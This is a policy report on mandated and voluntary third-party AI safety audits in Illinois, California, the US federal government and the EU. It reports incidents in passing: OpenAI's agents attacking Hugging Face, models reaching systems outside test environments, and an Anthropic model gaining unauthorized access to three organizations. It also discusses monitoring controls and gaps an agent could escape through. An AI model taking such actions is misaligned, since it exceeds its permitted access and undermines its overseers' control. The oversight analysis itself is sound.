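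Suppose a company publishes one framework for all three states that promises, "Two outside groups will test every new model for help with biological weapons before we release it." In 2028 it releases a model that only one group has tested. The Illinois auditor finds the second contract unsigned and reports a material deviation. The company must publish that finding within 30 days, so officials in California and New York can read it too. California's attorney general could then seek up to $1 million under SB 53 for the same broken promise. The attorney general would still have to prove the case, but could use the finding to guide the investigation.

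Other states can't count on the Illinois audit, because the auditor has no duty to check anything that only California or New York requires, and the redactions might hide details that another state would need. Developers may also weaken their promises before the audits begin in 2028. They would have to justify any material change publicly, and anyone comparing the 2027 and 2028 versions of a framework could see which promises were removed.

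Levi and colleagues suggest that a developer might run a trial audit before the law requires one. Since SB 53 is already in force, an auditor could test a company's California framework in 2027 and report any gaps while the company still has time to fix them. The Illinois publication rule applies only to audits the Act requires, so the company could keep the trial results private, in which case outsiders would not learn what had been wrong.

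### Verification organizations in California and Virginia

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private assessor that a government licenses and oversees. Licensing would fill a gap in the Illinois law, which doesn't require anyone to check auditors before they start work.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on third-party AI auditing, both described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models and systems. According to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state will certify organizations with enough technical expertise to review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence,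 transparency and integrity.

These laws regulate auditors but apparently don't make frontier developers hire any. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* analyzes an earlier version of the registry bill, which applied to audits that a state statute already requires. If the signed law kept that definition, the registry will have little effect on frontier developers until California mandates an audit. An auditor working under the Illinois law probably wouldn't need to register in California, because the audit requirement comes from another state's statute.

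Newsom's administration has since recommended a mandate. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report in November that calls for independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The report also recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. State standards could matter more than the audits themselves, because auditors could then judge adequacy as well as compliance, but California would first have to write a usable standard.

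Virginia's SB 384 calls for a study of verification organizations, a much smaller step than requiring developers to hire one. The study could usefully examine who should pay these organizations, how a state would discover that one had become too lenient, and whether a developer that passed a review should get any protection in court. California and Illinois will have some practical experience with these questions by 2029, so waiting would give Virginia better evidence, but it would have no audits of its own in the meantime.

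### The Assure Act

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (Assure) Act, which would amend SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

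Bauer-Kahan's office argues that SB 53 leaves the public too dependent on what companies choose to reveal. For example, it was unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met SB 53's reporting threshold, and much of what outsiders know about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. An evaluator inside the company might have seen the problem directly.

The bill would also remove one of the main weaknesses in the Illinois law. Because the state would assign the evaluator, the developer couldn't choose a lenient one, and the evaluator wouldn't need the developer's approval to return the next year. California would still need to find enough qualified evaluators.

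Continuous presence should also produce findings sooner. If a developer's system for monitoring its AI agents failed in March, an Illinois auditor might discover the failure in October and report it in December. An embedded evaluator could notice it the week it happened, when an emergency order might still help.

More companies would fall under the bill's strictest rules because it defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A startup that spends $400 million on that work but earns only $50 million would be covered, though it would not be a large developer in Illinois. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill also lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, as a catastrophic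 risk. Under the current laws, an auditor may have no reason to examine this risk unless the developer's own framework mentions it.

Mowshowitz reports that the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author of AB 1 and that Attorney General Rob Bonta and his department are co-sponsors. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new AI measures, though this doesn't commit either of them to AB 1. Lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the same day, including SB 27, which would limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

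Three employees of companies that AB 1 would regulate, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, also responded favorably to AB 1 and SB 27, according to Mowshowitz. They were giving their personal opinions, and Nanda said he hoped Google would support the bills. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, assuming legislators will fix its technical problems, so its details may well change.

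### Arguments over a state mandate

Supporters of the Illinois law argue that states must act because Congress hasn't. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were captive to interests that profit from the lack of regulation. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Neither argument shows that a compliance audit would prevent a catastrophe. The better argument for this law is that companies already make legally binding promises, and someone outside the company should check whether they keep them.

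A careful developer also has a commercial reason to support a mandate. If it already pays for outside tests and keeps good records of its decisions, an audit adds fairly little to its costs, while a careless competitor would have to improve its practices or publish a bad report.

Estimates from Brundage and colleagues suggest that cost is the weakest objection to the mandate. Even a $2 million audit would take at most 0.4 percent of a covered company's revenue. Staff time and security arrangements would add to this, and large developers must also pay the state a share of the cost of administering the Act. These expenses seem unlikely to determine whether a company can afford to build frontier models. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers extended the mandate to small developers.

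The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Illinois requires every company that is already a large developer to hire one starting on the same date, and Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits. New entrants such as accounting firms would compete for the same few technical specialists, and the ban on financial interests may exclude some firms with useful experience. If auditors remain scarce, developers may get thin reports from firms that are formally qualified but don't understand frontier models, and readers might find an inadequate audit more reassuring than no audit.

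The complaint that state rules conflict is partly right. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a national standard in the same three statutes. The statutes' definitions and frameworks are similar enough that one compliance program can meet most of the requirements, although deadlines for reporting incidents differ and only Illinois requires an audit. For now, the Illinois audit mandate doesn't conflict with the other two statutes.

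That could change if more states pass their own mandates. A developer might then need a yearly auditor for Illinois, state-assigned evaluators for California, and a third assessor somewhere else, all asking the same engineers for the same records. States could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's audits, provided the audit meets the strictest of their standards. Illinois has such a provision only for federal rules. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, and Congress could override the state laws.

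## Federal policy: the White House accord and the proposed FRONTIER Act

No federal law requires an AI developer to hire a safety auditor. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire one, and an executive order from June 2026 lets developers submit models for government testing before release. Both arrangements are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require audits nationwide and override much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

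### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

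The accord calls for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
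- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a company's internal controls include a program that shuts down an AI agent if it tries to reach the internet during a test. The internal team might test the program by having a harmless agent try to connect. The outside auditor would repeat some of those trials, invent others, and check whether the company had fixed earlier failures. The board committee would hear from both the auditor and the engineers, so the engineers couldn't easily keep a bad result from the directors.

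The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", so the audit is close to a compliance audit. If the company intended its program to monitor only ten of its twelve test machines, and the program does so, the auditor could report success even though an agent could escape from the other two.

The accord has no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting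 responsibility for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, since the accord includes no dates.

### The December deadlines

The dates came from a December 3 meeting between the companies and the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.

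The deadline for the board committee is less firm. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by January 31.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The reported commitments also don't specify which models the auditor will examine, what records it may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read its report. A company could apparently sign a contract for a two-week review of one public model, keep the results private, and still meet the December deadline.

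The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Auditors will be under contract a month before the companies must have minimum standards for the controls, and the board committees may meet before any auditor has reported. In that case, directors would have to rely largely on what management tells them when they review compliance. A second meeting after the first audit report would fix this, but the companies haven't announced a date for one.

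The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic can probably count METR's team, and OpenAI can probably count its four embedded assessors, though most of those assessors have narrow assignments. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) may have to change more to meet the deadline if they have no comparable arrangement.

The task force has used stricter language than the accord. When it started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). However, the accord gives the task force no way to punish a company that doesn't report incidents.

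### Government testing before release

Separately from the accord, Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models before public release. Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had canceled the signing of an earlier version in May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The order requires no license or clearance, so a developer may decline to take part and still release its model.

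The order applies to "covered frontier models" but left federal agencies to define the term. They had until August 1 to design the scheme. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the tests but also stops outsiders from checking whether the agency treats companies alike.

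Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Companies can decline to participate, which limits this danger, though perhaps not for long. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that participation may become an industry norm, and a company that stayed out could then look as if it were hiding something.

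The tests may build on CAISI's existing voluntary evaluations, which focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers and the government may also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early, so that these partners can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, and government testers can use classified knowledge of real threats. But they are testing a model rather than auditing the company, whose staff may already have used that model for months.

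### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House divides developers into three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, so the largest companies would have all of them.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any size | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
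| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to leave the lowest tier. A startup that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $40 million over three years would therefore need no auditor, however capable its models were.

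A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better training methods let a developer get the same capability from a tenth of the computing power, a model just as dangerous as today's could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

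### The yearly compliance audit

The bill's compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but it covers only the developer's compliance with its own framework.

The federal auditor would have a clearer right of access, because the bill lists "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials and records. The auditor could therefore insist on interviewing the engineer who ran a test. As in Illinois, the developer could still restrict note-taking.

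The bill also addresses vague promises, though its effect would depend on how demanding Commerce's rules were. Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. If those rules required developers to state a numerical limit and the date of each test, a company could no longer satisfy its auditor by promising to act "where appropriate".

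Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, and every day it continued would count as a new violation. A developer that published its audit report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### When are safeguards good enough?

For very large developers, an IVO would also judge whether the safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On the simplest reading, a model passes if

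anticipated benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible accident would do $10 trillion in harm. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody can currently estimate to within a factor of ten.

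Unlike the accord and the state laws, the definition at least gives the assessor a question to answer. But it also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass even with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. The people who would die in a catastrophe may not be the ones who benefit from the model, and the bill has no rule for how an IVO should weigh those deaths against other people's profits. Commerce could address some of this in its minimum requirements for assessments.

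### One assessment, by the calendar

Adequacy assessments would start well after the bill became law. If it were enacted on July 1, 2027, Commerce would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If Commerce then licensed the first IVO able to take a client on April 1, 2028, very large developers would have until April 1, 2029, to hire one, and the first report might arrive that October. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, so if no applicant qualified, these assessments would never begin.

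After that, the IVO would assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months. A report delivered on October 1 would lead to these steps:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 1 | The IVO sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time |
| By October 15 | The developer tells the IVO how it has fixed, or will fix, the problems |
| By October 22 | If the developer took its full 14 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate |
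| By October 31 | The developer files a response with Commerce, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the October 1 report |
| By April 1 | The IVO delivers its next report |

Commerce would get the report at the same time as the developer, which would leave the developer less room to negotiate over wording, although the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft first. The public would learn less, because the developer would have to publish the original findings but not the IVO's later opinion on whether the fixes were adequate.

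A developer could also reject the IVO's advice. The bill penalizes a company that fails to respond, but has no express penalty for one that responds and declines to make a change, though Commerce's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

If an earlier finding stopped being true, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report rather than wait for the next regular one. Suppose the developer gives its staff a much stronger model, and on December 3 the IVO concludes that the safeguards it approved in October no longer suffice. Its supplemental report would be due by December 10. The developer would then have seven days to reply, the IVO would have seven more to judge the reply, and Commerce would have to receive the result by December 31. This is a good way to handle outdated findings, but the publication rule doesn't cover supplemental reports, so the favorable October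 report could stay on the company's website, uncorrected, until the following spring.

Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. If an IVO decided that a model's safeguards had failed in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Getting and losing a license

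To become an IVO, an organization would submit a plan to Commerce describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. Commerce could license it only after finding that the organization was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. IVOs could use different methods, which makes sense while nobody knows what works best.

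It also creates a familiar danger, because the developer would choose its own IVO and might prefer the one with the easiest tests. The bill's main protection is the threat of losing the license. Commerce would have to revoke it if, among other things:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO seriously departed from it
- the IVO was no longer independent of the industry
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
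- models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

An IVO has a defense to the last of these if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to document the weaknesses they find. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of, and a developer that receives too many recommendations may overlook the important ones.

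Commerce could find it hard to revoke a license. If it had licensed only two IVOs, revoking one's license would leave the other to assess every very large developer. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

### Immunity for assessors

If a catastrophe happened, its victims could almost never sue the IVO that had assessed the model. The bill protects any IVO that held a license at the time of its assessment. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property would have no claim, even if the IVO had lied. Victims who did sue couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

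There is a reasonable argument for some protection. A catastrophe under the bill can involve more than $1 billion in damage, which would bankrupt a small research group, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Few qualified groups would apply for a license under that risk.

But the protection is broad. An IVO that carelessly skipped half its tests might lose its license but wouldn't owe the victims anything. A cap on damages, or immunity only for IVOs that had followed their own approved plans, would leave IVOs more reason to be careful. The immunity doesn't cover the developer, so victims could still try to sue the company that built the model.

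### Access and redactions

Very large developers would have to give an IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Any security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", a stricter test than the one for compliance auditors. The IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report. In practice, a developer could still withhold a document by not telling the IVO that it exists.

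The developer could omit trade secrets, security details, personal information and anything whose release would endanger the public from the published report. The federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the under secretary to review the redactions if they thought the developer had removed too much. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the full report in private. Journalists, customers and outside researchers couldn't request a review.

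Federal officials would see much more than Illinois officials do. The under secretary and the federal attorney general could demand the full IVO report and its supporting evidence. The rules for compliance audits are less clear. One clause provides only a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The second clause probably gives Commerce the full audit report, but Congress should clarify this before enacting the bill.

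### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If there was no time to warn the developer, the secretary could issue a provisional order that took effect on delivery and lasted at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed if the danger continued.

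An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by retraining the model slightly. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for up to 45 days. That is a serious drawback, but waiting for a judge could be worse if a model were out of control. An IVO's referral wouldn't guarantee action, since the bill sets no deadline for the secretary to respond.

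These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would protect developers from informal pressure and improvised bans, but it would stop the government from using other legal powers in an unforeseen emergency.

### What would happen to state laws

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. Because the bar covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, it would probably block most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois audit mandate, and the embedded evaluators that California's AB 1 proposes. Developers and states would probably fight in court over whether "new" means obligations that came after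 the federal law or any that went beyond it.

Whistleblower protections fall outside all three areas, so the state versions would probably survive. This matters because the bill includes no such protections.

The bill would preserve most state consumer law. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so an attorney general could sue a developer for falsely advertising a chatbot as safe. States could also regulate how people and businesses use or deploy AI, including through consumer protection and privacy laws, as long as they didn't impose substantive obligations on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. The bill would also preserve state laws that specifically protect children from AI.

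The hardest cases would involve companies that both build a model and sell it to consumers. Suppose a state required every chatbot company to report serious self-harm by adult users. This looks like a permitted deployment rule when applied to a small app that runs on someone else's model. But it might be a forbidden incident-reporting rule when applied to OpenAI, because the bill's description of incident reporting includes "safety or security incidents" in general, not just catastrophes. OpenAI might then be exempt from a duty that a much smaller competitor had to meet.

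The timing of preemption is a bigger flaw. The bill sets no later date for it, so state duties would presumably lose force the day the bill became law, while most federal duties would begin months or years afterward. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework and incident-reporting rules that day. Commerce would have until late December to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would have until July 2028 to publish the frameworks required by federal law and hire auditors. The Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 wouldn't happen. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

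In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident and assessment reports. They could also sue for the federal penalties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put a state's suit on hold.

### Support, objections and prospects

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws, and want the heaviest duties to fall on a handful of companies. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill is a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act.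 If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit proposal in September, the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments. This is a meaningful concession, since OpenAI would have to pay for the assessments. But it could also gain from the bill, because one set of federal rules would replace several state ones and might prevent stricter laws.

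Some critics of the bill want stronger audits. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. If an engineer waives a test in March and a manager writes the justification in October, just before the auditor arrives, the auditor may be unable to tell what the company knew in March. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and the evidence behind IVO assessments, but doesn't expressly require them to record decisions as they make them. Commerce could add that duty to its minimum requirements for frameworks, and the burden on developers would be small.

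### Federal action against state laws without Congress

The Trump administration has acted on state AI laws without waiting for a statute. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Taft notes that the order set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment of people by automated systems).

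The Colorado case concerns a different subject from the frontier laws and may not settle whether those laws are valid. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In the meantime, a developer that has signed the White House accord must still follow California's rules and prepare for those in New York and Illinois.

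## European Union rules on outside evaluation of AI models

Most of the companies in the White House accord also offer models in Europe, where they already have binding safety duties. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or fine these developers until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

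The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Outsiders instead examine models under a voluntary code of practice that several leading developers have signed. The European Commission can also examine models or appoint experts to do so.

### The four duties in Article 55

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

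That number may already be too low. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules said they wrote for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

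Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these developers to:

- evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise while a model is still in development
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

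A developer could do all of this with its own staff, because the article doesn't mention outside evaluators. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Developers have replaced most of their leading models since August 2025, so the later deadline doesn't apply to most of the current ones.

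### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) covers the duties in Article 55. A signatory writes a safety framework that states how much risk it will accept, what safeguards each level of risk will require, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after the framework is confirmed.

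At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the developer must also assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. An adequacy assessment covers the first question and a compliance audit covers the second, but neither of these reviews is an audit because the developer conducts them itself.

Outsiders have the narrower job of evaluating the model. Kodama and Chen quote the Code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the developer's own. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules, evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

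In return, the developer owes them adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk, access may include:

- the model's internal activity as it processes a request
- the scores it assigns to possible next words
- its chain of thought
- a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

Evaluators may also need the results of earlier tests and information about the training data. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the Code only partly defines "adequate" and limits access that would endanger the model's security, so a cautious developer and a demanding evaluator could both claim to be following it.

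### When a developer needs no outside evaluator

Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, while a new flagship with much stronger hacking capabilities should not. The developer makes this judgment first and may rely on the same benchmarks that an outside evaluator would have questioned.

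The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers too little time or insists on controlling publication might be turned down by every qualified group and then claim it. The European think tank interface proposed allowing the exception only after a four-week search, and wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help the AI Office judge whether the company had approached the right people, but the Code doesn't provide for it.

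### Who signed, and what signing means

Signatories of the safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Kodama and Chen. Developers that didn't sign, such as Meta, can show how they comply by comparing their measures with the Code's point by point. However, the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, as the Code itself states. Under Article 55, a company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows European harmonized standards, which are formal technical standards. A signatory that skips an outside evaluation has broken a voluntary commitment, but the Commission would probably have to show that the company also failed a duty in the Act before fining it. The missing evaluation would be useful evidence of that failure, because the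 company had chosen the Code as its way of complying.

### How the AI Office can examine a model

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). If a developer tells the office that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon but provides only a summary of its test scores, the office can demand the full records under Article 91. If those records aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 (European Commission).

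The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if nobody suspects the developer of breaking a rule. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an evaluation. Before either kind of evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission can demand much deeper access than most evaluators get by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lists model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logs of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to tune its model to the tests.

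The Commission also chooses the experts, either by appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly or by recruiting others through an open call. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, including developers other than the one under examination. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

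These rules address several weaknesses in the private agreements of autumn 2026, under which OpenAI, for example, decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. But the rules may make it harder to appoint the people who know the models best. Apollo Research and METR both have agreements with OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude either group, but the Commission would have to weigh those agreements before appointing either one to examine any developer's model.

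The public may learn less from such an evaluation than from an Illinois audit, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results.

### Orders and fines

After an evaluation, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission normally first holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

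Fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the largest Illinois penalty for a first violation. The higher maximum cited by CADE, €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, applies to prohibited uses of AI.

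The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access or gives a misleading answer to a request for information. It must first give the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing to its preliminary findings.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has started by sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

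Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Within weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission was asking how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. In separate requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

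It was unclear at first whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. Cornelißen reported in September that the Commission still had not said whether either company had received a request. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that both had. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen, as quoted, confirmed requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring but did not name either company.

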